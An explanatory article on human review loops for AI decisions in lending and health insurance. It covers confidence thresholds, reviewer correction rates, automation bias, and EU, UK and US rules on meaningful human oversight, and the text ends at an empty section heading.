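# Human Review Loops in Commercial AI Platforms: Bias Detection, Safety Checks and High-Risk Decisions in Finance and Healthcare

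## What a human review loop is and what it can change

A human review loop sends some of an AI system's outputs to a person, who accepts or changes them before they take effect, and records the person's answer. Organisations build these loops where a system handles more cases than staff could, and where a wrong answer may lose someone money or harm their health. For example, a bank may have one for software that reads scanned mortgage forms, and an insurer may have one for a model that judges claims. Most cases still go through without review. The loop is useful only if the reviewer sees most of the wrong outputs and recognises them as wrong.

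*Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, documentation from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes two ways to choose cases for review: people check either the outputs in which the model has low confidence or a random sample. AWS closed the service to new customers in July 2026, but other systems can use the same methods. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight matters most during live operation, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. A true review loop therefore holds the decision until the reviewer has answered. Sampling finished decisions costs less, but the review comes too late to stop, for example, a refusal letter from being sent.

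### One application, from model to record

Suppose the owner of a small catering business applies to a bank for a $15,000 loan and uploads her bank statements. The bank's model combines them with her credit history and returns the output "refuse" with a confidence score of 0.71. This score, usually between 0 and 1, is meant to show how likely the output is to be correct. If the scores are calibrated, about 71 of every 100 outputs with a score of 0.71 are correct, but many models' scores are not well calibrated.

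The bank has set a threshold of 0.80. Any case with a lower score, including hers, goes to the review queue to wait for a human reviewer. If the model had returned "refuse" with a score of 0.93, the bank would have refused her without anyone opening the file, to the extent the law allows.

A credit officer's options when reviewing a case depend on what the screen shows. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes a packet of evidence for each value the software extracts: the value itself, the exact text on the page, its location, any rule that converted the text into the value, the confidence score and the result of any consistency check. With that packet, the officer can see in a few seconds that the model read a monthly deposit of $4,250 as $2,450. Without it, the officer sees a low income and a recommendation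 to refuse that matches that income.

The officer changes the output to "approve". This is an override, a reviewer's decision to replace the AI's output with another. For credit scoring, the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, distinguishes low-side overrides, which accept a risk that the system rejected, from high-side overrides, which reject a risk that the system accepted. The bank then tells the applicant and stores the record. Lonkar recommends that the record include the reviewer's action, the time, a reason code and any later correction. It should also include the model's version, original output and score, because without them nobody can work out afterwards what the review changed.

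Lonkar sorts the results of review into four types: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else to settle. Only correcting an error justifies the cost of the loop, and a bank that counts completed reviews cannot tell how often that happens.

### Three kinds of human check

The credit officer reviews single cases, so he or she can find a misread deposit but not whether the bank refuses applicants from one group more often than equally sound applicants from another, because each refusal may look defensible in its own file. Detecting that pattern takes bias testing, which compares a system's outcomes or error rates between groups of people over many decisions. Telling officers to watch for unfairness does not help much either. The EDPS cites a study of field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some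 of whom received recommendations from an AI system that either was or was not designed to reduce bias. The investigators found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones.

Release approval comes before both. A person decides whether a new or retrained model may replace the one in use. A retrained model may be more accurate overall and yet give higher scores to its mistakes, so that more of them pass the same threshold of 0.80 and the only change the officers would notice is a shorter queue.

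Banks have an established form of human review called model validation. American bank regulators restated the practice in April 2026 in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validation generally happens before a model is first used, and sound practice includes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to get things changed. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

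### Who does what

A loop usually involves at least two organisations. The provider, often a cloud company, supplies the AI system. It builds or hosts the model, returns the output and the score, and may rent out the software that runs the queue. The deployer, here the bank, uses the system in its work. The bank sets the threshold, hires and trains the reviewers, and decides how many minutes a case may take. It remains responsible for the models it buys, because under the regulators' guidance the principles of model risk management apply to them as well, even where the vendor does not share the code and data.

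The reviewer decides individual cases. An independent validator, who may work for the bank or an outside firm, tests the model and takes no part in daily decisions. Regulators write rules and inspect records, and their requirements differ between lending and healthcare.

Of all these people, the reviewer has the least control over whether the job can be done. Following earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS names four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the information needed to judge the output, the actual freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's employment offices formally met the first condition. From 2014 to 2019 they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had the authority to change the category. But the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on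 when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

### An invented lender

The effect of a review loop is easiest to follow with a numerical example. The lender here is fictional, and its figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

The lender handles 10,000 applications a month, and its model gets 600 of them wrong, meaning that the output differs from what the lender's own policy would require on a fully checked file. This definition doesn't cover whether the applicant would have repaid, which the lender never learns for people it refuses. At a threshold of 0.80, 1,500 cases go to reviewers, including 360 of the model's 600 errors. The reviewers correct 216 of those errors and also overturn 57 outputs that were right.

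| Route | Cases | Model errors | Errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.80 or above, no review | 8,500 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Score below 0.80, reviewed | 1,500 | 360 | 216 | 57 | 201 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 216 | 57 | 441 |

Of the 441 remaining errors, reviewers never saw 240, saw 144 but let them pass, and introduced 57 themselves. The 1,500 reviews therefore reduced the number of errors by 159, or about a quarter.

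Two rates describe most of this. The capture rate is the share of all the AI's errors that reach a reviewer, here 360 of 600, or 60%. The correction rate is the share of the errors reviewers see that they put right, here 216 of 360, which is also 60%. Multiplied together they give the share of all errors that the loop repairs:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, and 36% of 600 is 216.

The share of errors corrected cannot exceed either rate. Even if reviewers corrected every error they saw, the 240 that never reached them would remain. If 95% of the errors reached reviewers but they still corrected only 60% of those, 258 would remain, not counting any correct outputs they overturned. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates payments in the American food assistance programme, varies the two rates separately for this reason. It starts from an AI that flags 80% of the errors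 it could detect and staff who correct 80% of those flagged, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. It finds that where ordinary review backs up the AI, failed corrections do more damage than missed flags, because an unflagged case can still come up in ordinary review, while a flagged case is not checked again.

Reviewing all 10,000 cases would leave the lender with more errors than reviewing none, if the reviewers still corrected 60% of errors and overturned 5% of right outputs (57 of 1,140). They would correct 360 errors and introduce 470, leaving 710 errors compared with 600 without review. At those rates, review reduces errors only where more than about one output in 13 is wrong. Nearly one in four is wrong in the queue, compared with about one in 35 among the other cases. The threshold therefore saves labour and also keeps reviewers away from cases where they would introduce more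 errors than they corrected.

Much of the theory of thresholds leaves out reviewer error. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out the best cut-offs for a given review budget, explicitly assuming that the reviewer is perfect. On that assumption the invented lender would have 240 errors left instead of 441. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, account for the reviewer by calculating the reliability of the whole system as the share of cases accepted automatically times their accuracy, plus the share reviewed times the success rate of review. For the lender that is 0.85 × 97.2% + 0.15 × 86.6%, or 95.6%. The 86.6% is only about 11 points above the 76% that a reviewer would score by clicking "accept" on every case in the queue.

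Whether errors reach the queue depends on how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones, which accuracy does not measure. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For agent and reviewers together to reach a target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's.

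*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports results from a loop in which an AI system and paid participants checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. With a threshold of 0.62, 280 sentences went to people, who worked without seeing the AI's answers. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. About 111 of the AI's 236 errors reached a person, a capture rate of roughly 47%, and the loop reduced total errors by about 30.

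Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on 1,586 harder and more varied questions, but it improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The model's confidence was much the same on right and wrong answers, so it did not help identify the cases worth a person's time. There were also few such cases, since people succeeded where the AI failed on only 8.9% of questions.

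### Automation bias and distrust

Some of the 144 errors that the lender's reviewers see and pass are hard cases that anyone might get wrong. Others get through because the model has already given an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes discounting information that contradicts the output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) divide it into two forms. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a credit officer doesn't open the bank statement because no warning appeared beside the income figure. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice,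 as when the officer confirms the model's mistaken refusal.

A high rate of agreement does not prove automation bias. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS therefore asks whether the officers' judgment was their own, but the answer depends on how often the system was right. At the invented lender, reviewers agree with the model in 82% of the queue, while perfect reviewers would agree in 76%.

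A better test compares people who see the machine's advice with people who do not. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) does this for requests for court rulings against defendants who have not responded. It counts over-reliance only where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers were right, which happened in a few cases for each legal requirement. The assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. Xu and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern among lay participants on the questions where their model was least sure. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that may be noise. The help came mostly from people adopting good suggestions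 and hardly at all from their rejecting bad ones.

The design of the review task can make the bias worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bank that requires a written justification for every override of the AI, but not for agreeing with it, creates the same incentive.

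The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, although it still outperformed humans overall. In the invented example, such distrust would appear among the 57 overturned outputs, along with plain mistakes. An officer who wrongly refuses a loan out of distrust harms the applicant as much as a model that wrongly refuses it.

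Training that makes reviewers more suspicious can therefore raise the correction rate and still leave the lender no better off. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and 10% of the correct ratings. Teaching videos are very different from loan files, but if the lender's reviewers acted on their disagreements at those rates, they would correct 158 of the 360 errors in the queue and overturn 114 of the 1,140 right outputs. The month's 1,500 reviews would reduce errors from 600 to 556.

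## Finding which financial decisions need a human reviewer

The invented lender uses a threshold to send reviewers the cases in which the model is least sure. The law instead classifies decisions by their effect on the applicant, so it treats a refusal scored 0.93 the same as one scored 0.71. None of the main EU, UK and US rules requires a person to examine every credit decision before it takes effect. Most concern adverse decisions, such as loan refusals. The rules differ in when a reviewer must step in and what that reviewer must know and be able to do.

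### Lending systems that the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk. These include evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, as opposed to companies, or establishing their credit score. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how the European Commission interprets the credit entry. The details may still change, because the law firm Slaughter and May noted that the consultation ran until 23 June 2026 and that the Commission had no formal timeline for adopting the guidelines.

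A lender cannot take a scoring system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because the class depends on the system's purpose. A provider may claim an exemption for a system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, and the amount of human involvement can help prove that claim. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and credit scoring nearly always counts as profiling, which EU data protection law defines as the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. Splitting a scoring system into modules does not avoid the classification either, because the Commission treats modules as one system where their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same principle to linked AI agents.

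| Lender's system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes | The score affects access to an essential service |
| Produces a credit agency's score, which another firm uses to decide | Yes | The firm that runs the system need not be the one that decides |
| Assesses creditworthiness and sets the interest rate in one process | Yes | A system that only sets prices would fall outside |
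| Assesses risk for credit life insurance, which repays the loan if the borrower dies | Yes | This counts as life insurance, a separate entry on the list |
| Detects forged bank statements | No | The Act exempts fraud detection, if that is the main purpose |
| Values the house that secures a loan | No | It assesses the asset and not the borrower |
| Watches existing loans for signs of default | No | The lender has already granted the credit |
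| Scores applicants only for holiday loans or premium credit cards | No | The Commission does not regard these as essential services |
| Scores companies from their accounts | No | Companies are not natural persons |

A lender that uses one scoring model for both mortgages and holiday loans has a high-risk system. A "no" in the table applies only to the AI Act. If software undervalues a house and the bank refuses the mortgage as a result, the applicant may still have rights under data protection law.

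### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between provider and deployer. *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

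Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In the caterer's case, the provider would have to give the bank a screen that lets an officer see why the model recommends refusal and change the result. The bank would have to train the officer to read that screen and give them the authority to act on it. Under Article 27, a lender that deploys credit scoring must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, and describe in the assessment how human oversight will work.

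Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a share of cases for review, a minimum time per case or a correction rate. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification. Deployers can otherwise decide how to organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider indicates. A lender could therefore have officers review individual files, or could argue that a small team is enough if it monitors the whole system and can intervene. Technical standards were supposed to narrow these choices, but they are late.

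That delay is one reason the legislators postponed the duties. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council signed on 8 July 2026, moves the start date for credit scoring and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review.

A credit model already in service on the new start date stays outside the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore run a 2026 model for years without having any duties to its reviewers under Article 26. Before approving each release, the lender should decide whether the update changes the design enough to end that exemption. Retraining the same model on newer data is harder to judge than replacing it with a different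 kind of model.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

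Lenders could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee confirm each refusal. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators issued in 2018, the employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The employee must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that it merely supplied information to customers, who took the decisions. The German court that referred the case had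 found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that if SCHUFA were right, the applicant would have no protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

The judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance on the model becomes strong. Frequent agreement does not prove strong reliance, but a lender would struggle to show that its officers made the decisions themselves if they almost never change a refusal and keep no record of what they looked at.

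An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit insufficient. In February 2025 the court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not satisfy this duty, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

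Consumer lenders have a broader duty under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. Because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, these rights apply even if a loan officer took part in the original assessment. The directive does not cover mortgages or business borrowing.

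Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, so a lender should check the current text before designing a review loop around it.

### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A lender may now automate refusals without relying on an exception, though stricter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must give the applicant information about the decision and a chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, according to the lawyer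 Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy reported that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, described it as a move from a prohibition with exceptions "to a right of challenge with safeguards".

What makes involvement meaningful is the subject of draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

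- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every decision about a person against these criteria before the lender acts on it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

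For the invented lender, this makes the threshold a legal boundary. The 1,500 applicants in the queue get a human decision, provided the officers meet the criteria. The other 8,500 get automated decisions, and any the lender refuses must be able to reach a person afterwards. If a retrained model gives higher scores, some applicants move from one group to the other even if the policy stays the same, so the lender has to update its notices when it updates the model.

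The test for meaningful human involvement is still developing. Ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count. The regulator, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming in November. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

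### Federal rules in the United States

US federal rules cover the model and the letter to the applicant, but barely address the human reviewer. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their 2011 model risk guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Non-compliance with the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although in a footnote the regulators reserve the right to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

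Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to track overrides, evaluate the reasons for them, and treat a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed rework. The monitoring section of the new guidance has no such instruction. Banks still have good reason to analyse overrides, but they can no longer cite the 2011 instruction if someone proposes to stop.

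The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it applies to a traditional scoring model but not to a language model that summarises the applicant's file for the officer. For generative and agentic tools, the regulators refer banks to their own risk management and governance practices.

The federal duty that most affects reviewers in practice concerns the reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or disclose the applicant's right to obtain them. The lender may not just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score.

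The official commentary on Regulation B explains where a lender's reasons for refusal must come from when it uses both a scoring system and a reviewer. If the scoring system refuses the application by itself, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the application passes the scoring stage but an officer refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses after looking at the file, the reasons must come from both. The invented lender's queue is a grey band in this sense, so a screen that lets the officer confirm a refusal with one click leaves the lender without the officer's reasons, which it must also give. A reason code picked at random would make the notice false.

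Regulation B does not require a person to take part in the decision, and it gives the applicant no right to appeal. The notice need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason.

### Colorado's right to a second look

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay that date. According to the law firm Cooley, the new law drops the old one's requirements that lenders have risk management policies and carry out annual impact assessments.

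The law applies when an automated system's output materially influences certain decisions, including those about financial or lending services. It does not cover tools for fraud prevention or money laundering controls. If the decision goes against the applicant, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language. A federal credit notice is sufficient if it contains everything the state law requires. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data and can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

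The statute defines the review in more detail than its European counterparts do. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must be trained for the task and must consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it, and must not "default to the system output".

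That last condition in effect prohibits automation bias, but the statute includes no measure for it. A lender could test reviewers on cases with known answers and record how often they correct wrong outputs. The statute also does not define "commercially reasonable". The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the review right. Only the attorney general can enforce that right, so a refused applicant cannot sue under this law. If a violation can be fixed, the lender normally gets 60 days to fix it.

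### One refused application under EU and US rules

Suppose the caterer from the earlier example trades in her own name in Germany and applies for €15,000. The model again misreads a monthly deposit of €4,250 as €2,450 and returns "refuse" with a score of 0.71. This time the officer sees only the wrong figure and the recommendation, and confirms the refusal.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR protects her depends on what the officer did. If he weighed her file and could have approved the loan, the decision was not solely automated, and the bank needs no exception. The right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment concerns automated decisions, so she could not count on it. She could still ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected, but she would have to find the wrong figure herself. If the officer confirms nearly every refusal within seconds, she has a good argument that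 the decision was solely automated. The bank would then have to justify the automation, re-examine her case on request and explain the result. If it told her that deposits of €4,250 would have led to approval, she would see the error at once.

The AI Act would not help her in December 2026. It would apply to a refusal in 2028 if the bank had introduced the model, or significantly changed its design, after the start date. The Commission's draft counts sole traders as natural persons unless the system uses only business data. This model also used her personal credit history, so she would count as one. If she had borrowed through a company, the system would not be classed as high-risk, even if the bank checked her personal finances as the company's backer.

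Now suppose she lives in Colorado and asks for $15,000. Regulation B covers business credit but has looser formalities for small firms. If her revenue was $1 million or less, the bank may tell her of the refusal orally, and it may disclose her right to the reasons when she applies. The reasons have to come from both the model and the officer. The bank might properly answer "insufficient income", since both relied on it, and she would learn nothing about the $2,450. She has no right to a second review under Regulation B and no rights at all under the model risk guidance.

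If the bank refuses her on or after 1 January 2027 and the state law has taken effect, she can ask for human review. The law's definition of a consumer includes any individual whose eligibility in Colorado a business evaluates, which appears to cover a sole trader. The new reviewer must consider the primary evidence, which here is the bank statement showing the $4,250. In both places, the mistake can come to light under the rules only if she suspects one and asks.

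### Can reviewers do what the rules assume?

Ben Green criticizes such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which compares 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies assign to them, and that the policies do harm by making faulty tools look safe and shifting blame for their errors to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before a democratic body approves it. He wrote about governments, but a bank's credit officers face the same difficulty.

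In a narrower legal argument, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but that awareness is hard to enforce. They add that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in design and context. One such cause is the extra work that discouraged corrections in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, which a bank's own rules could create even in a well-designed system.

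Green's objection is stronger against some laws than others. Under the AI Act, a weak reviewer does not release the provider from its other duties, which include data quality, accuracy and risk management. Under Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK successor, meaningful human involvement takes the decision outside the rules on automation. A lender then has a motive to appoint a reviewer who looks adequate on paper, and the applicant loses a right to challenge the refusal even though the review may catch nothing. The Consumer Credit Directive and the Colorado law avoid this problem because their rights apply whether or not an officer took part.

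The best reply to Green is that total error counts don't show who bears the errors. Suppose that 2,400 of the invented lender's 8,500 unreviewed outputs are refusals, and that about one in 35 is wrong, the same rate as for the other outputs. That makes 68 wrong refusals. If officers reviewed all 2,400 at their usual rates, they would correct 41 of these and overturn 117 refusals that were right under the lender's policy, so total errors would rise by 76. But 41 people would get loans that they should have had, and the lender, which chose to automate, would bear most of the losses from the 117 new errors, though loans that people cannot repay harm borrowers too. A legislator who cares more about wrongful refusals than about the lender's losses can reasonably accept that trade-off.

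An appeal also gives the reviewer information that routine review lacks, because the applicant can point to a misread deposit or send a newer bank statement. This is a stronger argument for a right to review on request than for routinely checking every refusal.

The reply fails if officers hardly ever overturn a confident refusal, and seeing a score of 0.93 may well discourage them from doing so. A lender can test this by mixing refusals it knows to be wrong with real ones and counting how many the officers correct. If they correct almost none, the lender should treat its confident refusals as automated decisions, give applicants the rights that apply to such decisions, and use the officers' time for appeals.

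## Finding which healthcare decisions need a human reviewer

American health insurance rules increasingly require a human reviewer before an insurer refuses to pay for care, whereas under most lending rules an applicant has to ask for one after being refused. These insurance rules cover payment decisions. Clinical decisions about diagnosis and treatment fall under medical device law, where much depends on whether a doctor can check the basis for the software's advice.

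### Software may approve, but a clinician must deny

Suppose a 58-year-old man in California breaks his hip. After surgery, his doctor asks the insurer to approve 20 days in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physical therapy. Some insurers require this approval, called prior authorization, before treatment. The insurer's model compares him with past patients and forecasts a 12-day stay. Most of the new rules apply to questions of medical necessity, such as whether he needs the other eight days, but not to administrative questions, such as whether his plan covers nursing facilities at all.

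*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% of which used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorization.

*California SB 1120* (2024) requires a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not software, to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. This rule does not cover approvals, so the model could grant the manager all 20 days without human review. If it granted only 12, that would modify the request, and a clinician would have to decide. An insurer that sends only outright denials to human review would miss this case.

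The invented lender's threshold doesn't apply here, because a person reviews every adverse output, however confident the model is. If the insurer follows the rule, the capture rate is 100% for wrong denials and zero for wrong approvals. The law allows wrong approvals to go unreviewed because they mainly cost the insurer money, and the insurer has its own reasons to look for them.

If clinicians review every wrong denial, the share that still reaches patients depends only on how often the clinicians correct them. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 denials a month and 200 of them are wrong. If clinicians correct 60% of the wrong denials, 80 patients still receive one, now approved by a clinician. If clinicians correct 5%, 190 patients do.

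### What the reviewer must consider

Four states passed laws in 2026 that follow California's principle but differ in how much they require of the reviewer. A similar rule has applied since 2024 to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide the benefits of the federal programme for people over 65 or with disabilities.

| Rules | What software may do | Who may deny | What that person must consider | In force |
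|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Anything except deny, delay or modify care | Licensed clinician competent in the issues | The requesting provider's recommendation, the clinical history and individual circumstances | January 2025 |
| Washington | Process and approve requests | Licensed clinician | The same three things as in California | June 2026 |
| Iowa | Make an initial review, but not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade | Clinician in the same or a similar specialty as the requester | No list for the first decision; medical records on appeal | AI limits July 2026, reviewer rules January 2027 |
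| Georgia | Take part in decisions, but not issue a denial before human review | A human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | No list | January 2027 |
| Utah | Assist, if the insurer discloses it | A person using independent medical judgment | More than another source's recommendation | January 2027 |
| Medicare Advantage | Assist, if it takes account of the individual patient | A health professional with relevant expertise | The patient's own circumstances | January 2024 |

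The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed with no votes against, is the clearest about approvals. It allows algorithms to process and approve requests but bars insurers from using them "without human review to deny care". California and Washington both require the insurer to give the reviewer the clinical history, so a screen showing only the model's forecast and a "confirm" button would not meet either law.

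Iowa's *House File 2635* puts more weight on who the reviewer is. If an orthopaedic surgeon requests the care, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty who is trained to treat the condition can deny it. The insurer's review organisation must send the surgeon a signed statement of the specific reasons. A different reviewer must handle any appeal, and the bill's list of material to consider, including the relevant medical records, applies only to appeals. A specialist could therefore meet the wording of the law on the first decision after reading very little, although the signed reasons would make that easier to detect.

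The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* is looser. It requires a clinical peer to participate in the human review and bars software from overriding that peer's judgment, but it does not define participation. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 319* comes closest to a rule against automation bias, since it bars the reviewer from relying solely on recommendations from any other source. The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a reviewer who glances at a two-line summary before accepting the model's advice has arguably relied on both.

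Some states regulate other points in the process, as Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026). Alabama requires the software to use the patient's medical history, which improves the recommendation but does not require the reviewer to read anything. Indiana bars insurers from paying a claim at a lower rate based solely on AI output, unless a health professional has reviewed the medical record. It also bars doctors and hospitals from submitting AI-prepared claims that nobody has checked.

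In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance that lets Medicare Advantage plans use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but doesn't let them end coverage based on that prediction without first reassessing the patient. If the warehouse manager were 68 and in such a plan, the insurer could use the 12-day forecast to help plan his discharge, but on day 12 somebody would have to check whether he still needed nursing care.

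None of these laws sets a minimum review time per case, but several set deadlines for decisions, which encourages shorter reviews. Washington gives an insurer three days to answer an ordinary electronic request and one day for an urgent one. California allows five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. If each of the 1,000 recommended denials takes a clinician 15 minutes to review, the insurer needs 250 clinician hours a month, or between one and two full-time clinicians. An insurer that hires fewer will either miss the deadlines or shorten the reviews, and patients and regulators notice missed deadlines much sooner than short reviews.

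An insurer that works in several states could build one review queue that meets the strictest rules: Washington's three items on the screen, Iowa's specialty match and signed reasons, and the shortest deadline. It would also need to record whether AI contributed to each denial. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), insurers in Washington must report each year the percentage of their denials that were aided by AI. Maryland requires quarterly reports on adverse decisions that state whether software played a part. These reports will show how much insurers use AI, but a regulator would also need to know how often clinicians rejected the software's advice and how often they should have rejected it.

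### Plans that state law does not reach

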